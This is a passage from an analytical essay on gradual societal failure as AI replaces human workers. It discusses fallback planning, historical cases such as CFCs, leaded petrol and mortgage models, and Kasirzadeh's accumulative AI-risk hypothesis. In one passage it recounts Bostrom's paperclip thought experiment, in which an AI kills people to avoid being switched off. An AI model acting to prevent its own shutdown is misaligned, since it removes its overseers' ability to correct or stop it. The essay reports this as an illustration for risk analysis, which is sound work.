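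Competition can also reward caution, since a chain that stays open while its rivals' shelves are empty will gain customers. With these figures, though, the fallback would pay for itself only if each failure it avoided were worth at least £500 million to the chain. A more dependable solution is for a regulator to require every chain to keep a fallback. Prices might rise by about 1 per cent, but no chain would lose customers because it kept one.

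Some people who work on infrastructure security already see this kind of pressure. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* says that essential services used to introduce technology through a predictable cycle of planning, procurement, testing and gradual integration, but that competition and the promise of efficiency are now disrupting it. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, makes a similar complaint about industry, although he runs a company that sells security for industrial systems. Neither source shows that a firm tried to give up AI and failed because of its competitors, and others argue that AI adoption in safety-critical work is slow.

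A benefits office has no competitors, but it still has to justify its spending to a finance ministry. Officials who ask for money to employ people the AI has made unnecessary will have to explain why that money should not go to a school or hospital instead.

### What a tested fallback requires

A plan to "switch to manual" is of little use if nobody has tried it. A fallback needs enough people, regular drills, a time limit for switching over, and a budget that managers can't quietly spend on something else.

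The number of people needed depends on which functions are essential. If the claims office loses its AI, conventional software could keep paying existing claimants last month's amount, and the office could correct any mistakes later. Staff would then have to decide only urgent new claims. If there are 200 of those a day and each person can decide 10, the office needs 20 caseworkers instead of 1,360. They have to be people who still decide claims regularly, and they need a short form and a copy of the records that doesn't depend on the AI's supplier.

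In a drill, the office would turn off the AI for a day without warning and measure how many claims the staff decided and how many they got wrong. It should also rehearse the harder case, in which the AI keeps running but gives bad answers. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch it off and a rule for when to do so, such as when it gets more than three of a hundred test claims wrong. Otherwise, staff may spend the first day of a crisis looking for a manager who will take responsibility for switching it off.

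The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough to maintain skill. After the AI tool arrived, the centres still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, which is far more practice than any drill would provide, yet their unaided detection rate seemed to fall. If that result is right, an organisation has to measure how well its people work without AI as well as letting them practise.

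Noticing a failure, deciding to switch and getting the fallback running must together take less time than people can go without the service before serious harm begins. Suppose a city's shops hold three days' food. If the chain that runs them takes a day to notice that its orders are wrong, half a day to decide what to do, and two days to bring in its buyers, the shelves are empty for half a day. The chain could prevent this by holding four days' food or bringing the buyers in faster.

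In some jobs, people have almost no time to take over when automation fails. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had a little over four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the plane crashing into the Atlantic in 2009. The Conversation quotes one of the pilots as saying "we don't understand anything". Nobody can call in a replacement in that time, so the people already at the controls have to be in practice.

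Keeping the 20 caseworkers need not be enormously expensive. If each costs £40,000 a year, together they cost £800,000, or 80 pence for each of the million people on the office's books. But cutting them is an easy saving for a manager, because nothing will seem to go wrong. In 2024, PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science and technology, recommended that boards and chief executives put more resources into resilience. It also wanted the federal cybersecurity agency to work with the commissions that oversee local utilities to ensure the necessary investment. This could work well for utilities, because a commission that sets prices can let a company recover the cost from its customers.

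### Skills that nobody needs back

Old skills fall out of use all the time, and people seldom regret it. Few people can shoe a horse or calculate a square root by hand. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that much of the research on earlier technologies gives little support to the fear of lost skills, and that a person working with AI is often more capable than before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

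An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up one response to that study as "who cares if more cancer is identified". This is a good argument if the tool finds more cancer and is always available. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. In the Polish centres, even with the tool on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent from before the tool arrived, though after adjustment the difference could be due to chance.

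Giving up a skill is safe when the substitute is reliable and comes from independent sources. Pocket calculators, for example, rarely make mistakes, are made by many companies, and break one at a time. Someone whose calculator fails can borrow another, so society doesn't need to keep people trained to work out square roots by hand.

Satellite navigation is reliable, but an enemy can jam the signal for every ship in an area at once. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, years after dropping the subject. It could do so because the method was in books and some people still knew it.

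An AI model that decides claims in every office is more like satellite navigation than a calculator, because a single fault or a supplier's decision can affect all the offices on the same day. Claims work is also harder to relearn from books than astronomy, because old star tables stay accurate while a caseworker's knowledge of which landlords write false letters goes out of date within a few years. Letting the skill go is easier to justify if several suppliers offer models that make different mistakes and run on separate infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a wider loss, in which societies stop investing in human abilities because AI makes those abilities less valuable.

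## Earlier technologies adopted before their effects were understood

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is still easy to change, people don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. Once it is established and hard to remove, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

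Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that his dilemma has been less severe than he feared. Industrial democracies have managed even very new technologies well when the harm came through a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. They have struggled when the route was new, when the harm depended mostly on how people responded, or when the technology was so loosely defined that lawmakers couldn't say what to regulate. The article puts AI in this last group.

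### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and chloromethane, which were toxic, flammable or both, according to C&EN's *Research on chlorofluorocarbons designated a chemical landmark*. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could do the same job without poisoning anyone or catching fire. CFCs also needed only a small pump, according to Lawrence Hall of Science's *CFCs Are Invented*. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans and foam.

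CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy something like 100,000 ozone molecules.

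CFCs were in use for more than forty years before anyone knew they could destroy ozone. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected CFCs in the air across the Atlantic, wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism a year later. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. But in 1982 the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* still advised against changing the Community's policy, because new research had not substantially reduced the uncertainty.

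In 1985, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which no model had predicted. They could see the decline because the survey had measured ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of destroying it. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

The reversal went remarkably well. World consumption of the substances the protocol controls fell by 99 per cent between 1986 and 2020, according to the European Environment Agency, although someone appears to have resumed making one of them illegally around 2012. The agency doesn't expect the ozone layer to recover fully before the second half of this century, because the old CFCs are still up there. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reports that at its worst the 2025 Antarctic hole was missing over 25 per cent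 less ozone than the 1990–2010 average. (Weather makes the hole vary from year to year, so one small hole proves little.)

Several things made phasing out CFCs easier than Collingridge would have expected. Fairly few companies made them, and those companies could earn money from the replacements. People who owned refrigerators didn't care which gas was inside, and nobody had to go back to using ammonia in home refrigerators. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

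### Leaded petrol

Midgley had already invented leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel. This let carmakers build engines that got more power from the same petrol.

Alcohol could do the same job as lead. That same year, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol. American government tests in 1933 found that a 20 per cent alcohol blend performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol. Alcohol's drawback was its cost, which Midgley put at two dollars a gallon if it was made from farm waste. It was also likely to earn much less for General Motors and its partners, which had set up a company to sell the lead additive.

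Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it was widely used. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect along busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Over the next few years about a dozen workers died at plants that made the lead additive. At a public conference in May 1925, the industry's supporters argued that 27 months of sales had produced no known poisonings among the public. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson answered that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed.

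A committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers to assess the safety of leaded gasoline. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure or wider use might lead to a different conclusion and said that research must continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next forty years, General Motors and the lead additive's manufacturer paid for all studies of the additive.

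Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led much of this work, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that everyone at the plant had been breathing lead, so he tested farmers outside Mexico City and found it in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that Kehoe had no unexposed comparison group. Officials who want to know how an AI model has affected decisions about benefits will also lack a comparison group if every office adopted it in the same year.

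Health was one reason for phasing out leaded petrol, but perhaps not the main one at first. Carmakers planned to fit catalytic converters to meet new American air-quality rules, and lead ruins the converters. General Motors had sold its stake in the lead additive business in 1962, so it had little reason to object. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down on health grounds in 1973, and makers of the additive challenged the order in court and lost. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 per cent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

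Needleman was a party to this dispute, because the industry attacked his research on lead and children's intelligence. But the warnings of the 1920s and the fall in blood lead are both on the public record.

### Mortgage models before 2008

In the 1980s, an American who wanted a mortgage usually had to satisfy a loan officer, who might know which local factory was about to close. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, introduced programs that could assess an application in minutes. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that Freddie Mac's program predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served badly. Freddie Mac staff took part in the study, but the finding is plausible because human underwriters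 could be slow and prejudiced.

Lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors, who saw a borrower's credit score and a few other figures but not what the loan officer had learned by talking to the borrower. *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) found that as these sales grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the reported figures. Models fitted to earlier loans then predicted too few defaults, particularly among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

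Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 10 of them will default. Loan officers spot six of the 10 and turn them away, so the bank makes 94 loans and four go bad, a default rate of 4.3 per cent. A model fitted to those records predicts a 4.3 per cent risk for this score. If the bank then replaces the officers with the model and lends to all 100, 10 per cent default. The model was accurate when its makers tested it on past loans because the officers had already turned away most of the applicants who would have defaulted.

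Credit-rating agencies used models to rate securities made from thousands of mortgages. Those models gave too little weight to the chance that house prices would fall across the country at once. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) by an official American commission. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities it had given that rating in 2006.

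About 11,000 property appraisers signed a petition saying that lenders pressed them to inflate valuations and blacklisted those who refused, and in 2004 the FBI warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud. Neither the appraisers nor the FBI predicted a worldwide crisis. The models were only one of several causes, along with cheap credit and banks that had borrowed far too much, and the commission's members disagreed about how much each one mattered.

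Investors stopped buying the mortgage securities in 2007, governments rescued the banks, and in 2010 Congress required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay. Lenders still use automated underwriting, under tighter rules, and have not gone back to relying on loan officers' judgment as they did in the 1980s.

### Social media feeds

Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and later ranked posts by how likely each user was to respond to them. Ranked feeds took over part of a newspaper editor's job, deciding what many people see first. They made it easy to keep up with friends and gave people with no access to a printing press a chance to be heard.

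Researchers still disagree about the harm from social media. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Most of these colleges got Facebook before the News Feed existed, so the study is about social media in general rather than the feed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier and less polarised, and they knew less about the news.

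Experiments on feed ranking have given mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) made hostile political posts more or less prominent in people's feeds on X. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had roughly the opposite effect.

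All of these experiments changed what individuals saw while everyone around them carried on as before. They can't measure how ranked feeds affected newspapers or the way politicians talk, and those effects would also reach people who never opened an account.

Social media companies may have known more about their products' effects than outsiders did. Internal research disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, found that Instagram worsened body-image problems for about a third of the teenage girls who already had them. The research relied on the girls' own reports, and Facebook said the press had misrepresented it.

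Social media adoption has been only partly reversed. *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, on Schneier on Security, points out that it is hard for one person to leave a platform if all their friends stay, and harder still to arrange for everyone to leave together. Governments can act for everyone at once, and Australia has required the main platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. The same essay predicts that personal AI assistants will be even harder to leave, since people would have to teach a new one everything the old one had learned about them. That is a reasonable guess about incentives, but there is no evidence yet about harm. Of all these cases, social media fits Collingridge's dilemma best, because billions of people came to rely on the platforms before researchers could agree on their effects.

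### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operators connected telephone calls by hand, and the work was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. The switches let callers dial for themselves and saved the company money in large cities.

AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching in different cities at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measure the effects in *Answering the Call of Automation*. The number of young operators in a city fell by at least half soon after the change. The young women who came of age afterwards were no less likely to have jobs than those before them, because they found work as secretaries and typists or in restaurants. The women who were already operators did worse, which data on young women's employment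 alone would not have shown. Ten years later they were less likely to be working, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, but AT&T did not start adopting the technology widely until after the First World War, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978. In a companion paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain that AT&T had organized almost every other part of its business around its operators. The company had to redesign billing and telephone numbers before the switches could work. For decades, operators still handled long-distance calls and helped people in difficulty.

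Telephone operators had also done work that automatic switches could not do. In small towns they tracked down doctors and raised fire alarms, and Americans did not begin to get a single emergency number, 911, until 1968. Still, replacing operators with switches went well, likely in part because it was obvious whether a call had been connected correctly. A caller connected to the wrong house knew within seconds, while someone wrongly refused benefits may never find out that the decision was a mistake.

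### Ignorance and ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies, distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under *risk*, people know what harm could happen and how likely it is. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible harm but not its probability. Under *ignorance*, they don't know what the harm would be. The agency classes CFCs before 1974 as ignorance, though it acknowledges in the report's introduction that people may have missed earlier clues.

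Everyone at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol knew that lead was poisonous, but not how much of it would reach the public. The companies and the government could have found out but didn't. Robodebt and Horizon were similar, since people in charge of both had been told of serious problems.

Ignorance and ignored warnings also need different remedies. Nobody in 1935 knew of the danger to the ozone layer, so more honesty would not have saved it. The agency recommends guarding against ignorance through long-term monitoring, attention to warning signs such as a chemical that never breaks down, and enough variety that society doesn't depend on one technology. An organisation that adopts AI could follow this advice by keeping records from before the change and leaving a few offices on the old system for comparison. Ignored warnings call for research that the seller doesn't pay for and an official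 who has to act on it.

Slow systemic failure from AI is mostly a case of uncertainty. Many people have described how it could happen, so nobody could later claim not to have known about the risk, as was the case with CFCs. But they don't give probabilities, and they rarely identify which substitutions are dangerous. Utilities that went online in the 1990s faced much the same uncertainty.

Thirteen years passed between the first clear warning about CFCs and a treaty, while the United States took 51 years to get from the 1922 warning about leaded petrol to a national rule to phase it down. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* argues that people correct local harms sooner than global ones, but its own examples are leaded petrol as a local harm and CFCs as a global one. Ready substitutes and dramatic measurements seem to have mattered more than whether the harm was local or global.

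### How far the comparison with AI holds

Anyone who collects stories of technologies that went wrong will find warnings that people ignored. Nobody knows how common serious delayed harm is or how often warnings about it are right, but suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new technologies do such harm, and that people warned about all 20 and about 200 of the harmless ones. A historian who studied only the 20 harmful technologies would find that the warnings were always right, even though only one in eleven was (20 out of 220).

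In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated something harmless. They found that only four were clearly false alarms, including the artificial sweetener saccharin and the 1976 American swine flu scare. About a third of the cases involved real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that false alarms are rare, but their strict definition requires that a government acted and that scientists were highly confident there was no danger. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism did a lot of damage but doesn't count, because no government regulated the vaccine in response.

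Successes are also less famous than failures. Civil aviation could easily have been disastrous, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits its safety to backups and training built into the whole industry. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, before anyone had been hurt. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held months of public meetings, wrote its own safety rules and went on to become a centre of the biotechnology industry. Both cases are evidence that societies don't always act too late.

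None of these technologies brought down a civilisation. That is some evidence that people usually correct their mistakes in time, but it is weaker than it looks, because we could not be studying these cases if our civilisation had collapsed for good. Near misses are a little more informative. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had happened to choose bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there might have been an ozone hole over the whole world by the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the good outcome to "good fortune rather than good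 judgement".

Even so, the simulation assumes that nobody would have reacted as the ozone disappeared, which is hard to believe. Losing that much ozone would have been a catastrophe for health and farming, but that alone would not prove that people could never have recovered.

In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews advises people who reason by analogy to compare several cases and ask whether the similarities are the ones that matter. The largest difference here is that CFCs and lead are chemicals, while an AI system that replaces a caseworker makes decisions. A CFC molecule behaves the same way in every country, so the mechanism Molina and Rowland found applied everywhere. The effects of an AI system depend on its instructions, on updates from the supplier, and on how people change their behaviour in response to it, so there may be no single mechanism to discover or substance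 to ban.

AI is in some ways easier to check and correct than a technology like CFCs. An office can test a model on old cases before using it and record every decision, and a supplier can correct every copy within days, while CFCs from the 1970s are still destroying ozone. But if an AI system is withdrawn, somebody still has to do its job. Chemists could develop a replacement for CFCs after the harm was known, while refrigerators kept running. If the replacement for an AI system is a trained workforce, the organisation needs to start preparing it years before the system is withdrawn.

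For this reason the mortgage models are a better guide to AI than either chemical. They made decisions, were more accurate than the people they replaced, and became less reliable as lenders adapted to them. Their failure contributed to a worldwide crisis. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009, and millions of families lost their homes. But governments and central banks still had the money, staff and authority to intervene, and most economies were growing again within two years. None of these cases is a precedent for a crisis in which AI has also replaced much of the staff who would run the rescue.

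## Whether accumulated damage could end in collapse

The world recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a long series of limited AI problems could end in a collapse from which people never recover.

She calls the more familiar account of AI catastrophe the *decisive hypothesis*. In it, an AI far more capable than people causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The best-known illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people so that they can't switch it off, and may turn their bodies into paperclips. Every resource it gains helps it gain more, and nobody can stop it.

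Her alternative, the *accumulative hypothesis*, has four premises.

1. Many AI systems of different kinds cause limited disruptions.
2. The disruptions interact as they spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces, and make one another worse.
3. Together they wear down society's resilience, including its ability to correct its own mistakes.
4. A modest trigger then causes a collapse from which people cannot recover.

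Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. Her hypothesis is broader than slow systemic failure because the disruptions she includes are not only the effects of AI replacing parts of a system, but also crimes such as cyberattacks and forged videos. Evidence that criminals misuse AI would support her first premise, but it would not show that replacing a caseworker with AI is dangerous.

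### From gradual damage to a modest trigger

A small model with invented numbers shows how worn-down resilience could make a modest trigger dangerous. Let D be the amount of unrepaired damage in a society. AI adds c units a year, and people repair a share of what is there. They start by repairing half of it, but damage gets in the way of repair, so the share falls by half a percentage point for each unit of damage. Each year, D changes by

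c − (0.5 − 0.005D) × D.

If c is 10, damage settles at about 28 units, where people repair as much as AI adds. After a shock of 40 units, repairs bring damage back down to about 28. But if a shock pushes damage above about 72, repairs can't keep up and the damage grows every year. If c is 12, damage settles at 40, and a shock of more than 20 units is enough to make it grow every year. If c is above 12.5, damage never settles, and the society collapses even without a shock.

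So a 20 per cent rise in yearly damage more than halves the largest shock this society can survive. Kasirzadeh does not offer such a model. She leaves the real thresholds to future work and proposes computer simulations to study how the disruptions interact.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that a society's condition matters more than the trigger that hits it. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study of 324 premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Kohler, an archaeologist on the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and disasters are often just triggers, and that whether they lead to collapse depends on what is going on inside the society. But a state can end through conquest or a coup while most of its people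 carry on farming. The University of Exeter also notes that modern societies differ from these states in many ways. According to *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), there is little agreement on what causes collapses or whether they share a mechanism.

Other evidence goes against the third premise. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough measure of population in 16 regions over 30,000 years, and identified 154 downturns. Populations that had gone through more frequent downturns suffered smaller losses in later ones and recovered from them better. If that pattern holds today, a series of limited AI failures might leave a society stronger.

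Small failures would probably build resilience only if people felt them and learned from them. An AI tool that absorbs small shocks without its users noticing gives them no practice, as Bainbridge observed of automatic controls. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers in Greenland, who came to live on a narrow diet of seafood, which protected them when crops failed but left them more exposed when the North Atlantic cooled over a longer period.

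### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, forged videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead separate economic blocs.

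In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems grow into failures in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

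Kasirzadeh cites evidence for many of the background conditions, such as the use of phone-hacking software against Greek opposition politicians and Polish civil society groups. Some of her evidence is thinner than she suggests. She says one study documents self-censorship across several societies and links it directly to AI surveillance, but the study is qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can't establish how common the effect is. The figure for lost jobs is part of her hypothetical scenario, and most firms that answered surveys in early 2026 reported no effect on employment.

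She gives no sources for the sequence that follows the attack, although some of its steps have precedents. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand, which they could do because they still knew how. The 2003 blackouts in North America and Italy spread much further, but engineers restored most of the power within a couple of days. The flash crash of 2010 is evidence that automated trading can amplify a fall in prices and that a five-second pause in trading can stop one.

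Blackouts do not reliably lead to riots. New Yorkers looted shops on a large scale during the blackout of 1977, but the much larger one in 2003 was mostly peaceful. Kasirzadeh could reply that the blackout in her scenario comes after fifteen years of growing distrust and inequality. *The people's history of collapse*, which discusses Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*, also says that inequality makes societies fragile. The step from riots to wars between countries has the least support.

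The trigger in this story is also a deliberate attack. In a pure case of slow systemic failure, the trigger would have to be something unintended, such as a flood or a faulty update.

### What each step would need

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from an AI hazard to an existential outcome into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. The table applies the steps to the city whose supermarkets replaced their buyers.

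| Step | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|
| From hazard to real harm | The purchasing tools control orders that matter, and their mistakes get past the remaining checks |
| From harm to wide spread | Other cities and industries depend on the same tools or suppliers and have no usable alternative |
| From spread to failed intervention | People can't notice the trouble, agree on what to do and start a fallback in time |
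| From failed intervention to a catastrophe for civilisation | Food, water or power fails across much of the world for long enough to break governments and industry |
| From catastrophe to failed recovery | Survivors lack the people, knowledge, materials or cooperation to rebuild |
| From failed recovery to an existential outcome | Something prevents them from ever regaining what they lack |

Robodebt and Horizon are evidence for the first step, and both scandals also show that intervention can come years late. The outages of 2025 and 2026 are evidence for limited versions of the second step. Nobody has observed AI cause the last three steps.

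Blocking any essential step would prevent collapse by this path, but the first step is hard to block. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the hazard is AI that can do many jobs well, which is what people want from it. Much of the protection therefore has to come later, in how people fit AI into society.

Multiplying the chances of each step as if they were independent could greatly understate the risk of collapse, because one cause can affect several steps. For example, a lack of staff who can do the work by hand could cause both intervention and recovery to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about such shared causes because the institutions that would contain a disaster are often the ones that would rebuild afterwards. They add that a society can keep its equipment and experts and still be unable to get them to where they are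 needed.

### Why permanence is the hardest part

Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. A society can meet that definition and later recover, but the fourth premise of the accumulative hypothesis requires much more than that.

Even the runaway damage in the small model need not be permanent. If the collapse cuts power to the AI systems, they stop adding damage, and a society with fewer than 100 units of damage can then repair itself, slowly at first. It cannot recover only if damage reaches 100, the level at which nobody can repair anything.

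Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. This connectedness is a good reason to expect wider and faster damage, but not permanent damage; after the COVID-19 recession, the world economy was growing again in 2021.

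Connections between countries might still matter for recovery, because a worldwide collapse would leave no intact countries to help the others rebuild. Jehn (2024) estimates in *How long until recovery after collapse?* that a pre-industrial society typically takes about 500 years to become a rich modern one. China reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such countries to learn from, though they might be able to learn from surviving libraries.

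Jehn estimates that people who had gone all the way back to hunting and gathering would need about 5,000 years to industrialise again, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. They would spend roughly 2,000 years establishing farming, 2,500 building complex states and 500 industrialising. Jehn pieced these guesses together from different societies. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to a pre-industrial level unless the collapse had ruined the environment, but is much less sure about industry, which arguably arose only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Earlier generations have used up much of the easily mined coal and ore, though the ruins would be full of refined metal.

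A world that farmed but never industrialised again would be a borderline case. Sienicki and Sienicki do not require recovery to restore today's technology, as long as people can sustain a viable civilisation.

The archaeological record is moderately encouraging. The median downturn that Riris and colleagues studied lasted 98 years. In 86 per cent of the downturns, the population was still smaller at the end than at the start, but in about 40 per cent it had regained at least nine-tenths of its earlier level. But these declines were regional, and people could move in from elsewhere. Jehn also worries that modern civilisation might recover slowly because it has had so little practice at recovering.

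Substitution could make recovery harder if people no longer knew how to run power stations or food supplies without AI. It seems very unlikely to make recovery impossible, because many farmers would never have depended on AI and plenty of books would survive. The wars in Kasirzadeh's scenario might do permanent damage, but the argument for permanence would then depend on the weapons, and AI would be one cause of the wars. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated disruptions cause a catastrophe but not an existential one. The evidence supports that version much better.

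### Jedlička's objection

All this assumes that people don't correct the damage as it builds up. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this assumption is where the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues go wrong. He argues that they include feedback that makes harm worse but none that corrects it, such as anger over a harmful program forcing a government to withdraw it. He calls the scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that in them technology develops by its own logic and society merely receives the effects.

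First, he thinks they leave out people's beliefs. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, people will respond to what they think AI is doing. Many blamed AI for the outages of November 2026 before anyone had established the causes.

People also organise. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička observes that the workers AI threatens are now often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He expects conflict between them and people whose jobs depend on AI. The split could deepen because some people will grow attached to AI companions, while others will feel that AI is taking away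 their freedom and will fight back.

Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The gradual scenarios, by contrast, tend to assume a fairly uniform process.

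He somewhat overstates his charge about feedback. Kasirzadeh's account allows for local recoveries, and people in it riot and resist surveillance. But their resistance only makes things worse, and she doesn't explain why attempts at correction would keep failing. That missing explanation matters a great deal to her argument. In the small model, if protests led a government to cut yearly damage from 12 units to 10, the largest shock that society could survive would rise from 20 units to about 45.

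Jedlička's alternative starts from the *technological singularity*, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. He proposes that the expectation of such a point could cause an abrupt upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives or even if it never does. For example, voters who expect AI to take every job within five years might elect a government that closes the data centres. Their prediction would then have helped prevent those job losses. Protest counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to change the course of AI development.

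This is plausible but hard to test. Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he acknowledges that he hasn't worked out when each of these social forces would be decisive. His historical cases show that people often resist new technology, but don't show that the resistance usually succeeds.

### How a defender could reply

Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis can take several answers from Jedlička. He concedes that events could follow a gradual scenario for years or decades before unrest breaks out, and by then it may be too late for moderate measures. Once damage in the small model reaches 80 units, for example, cutting the yearly addition to 10 no longer stops the runaway, and the addition would have to fall below 8.

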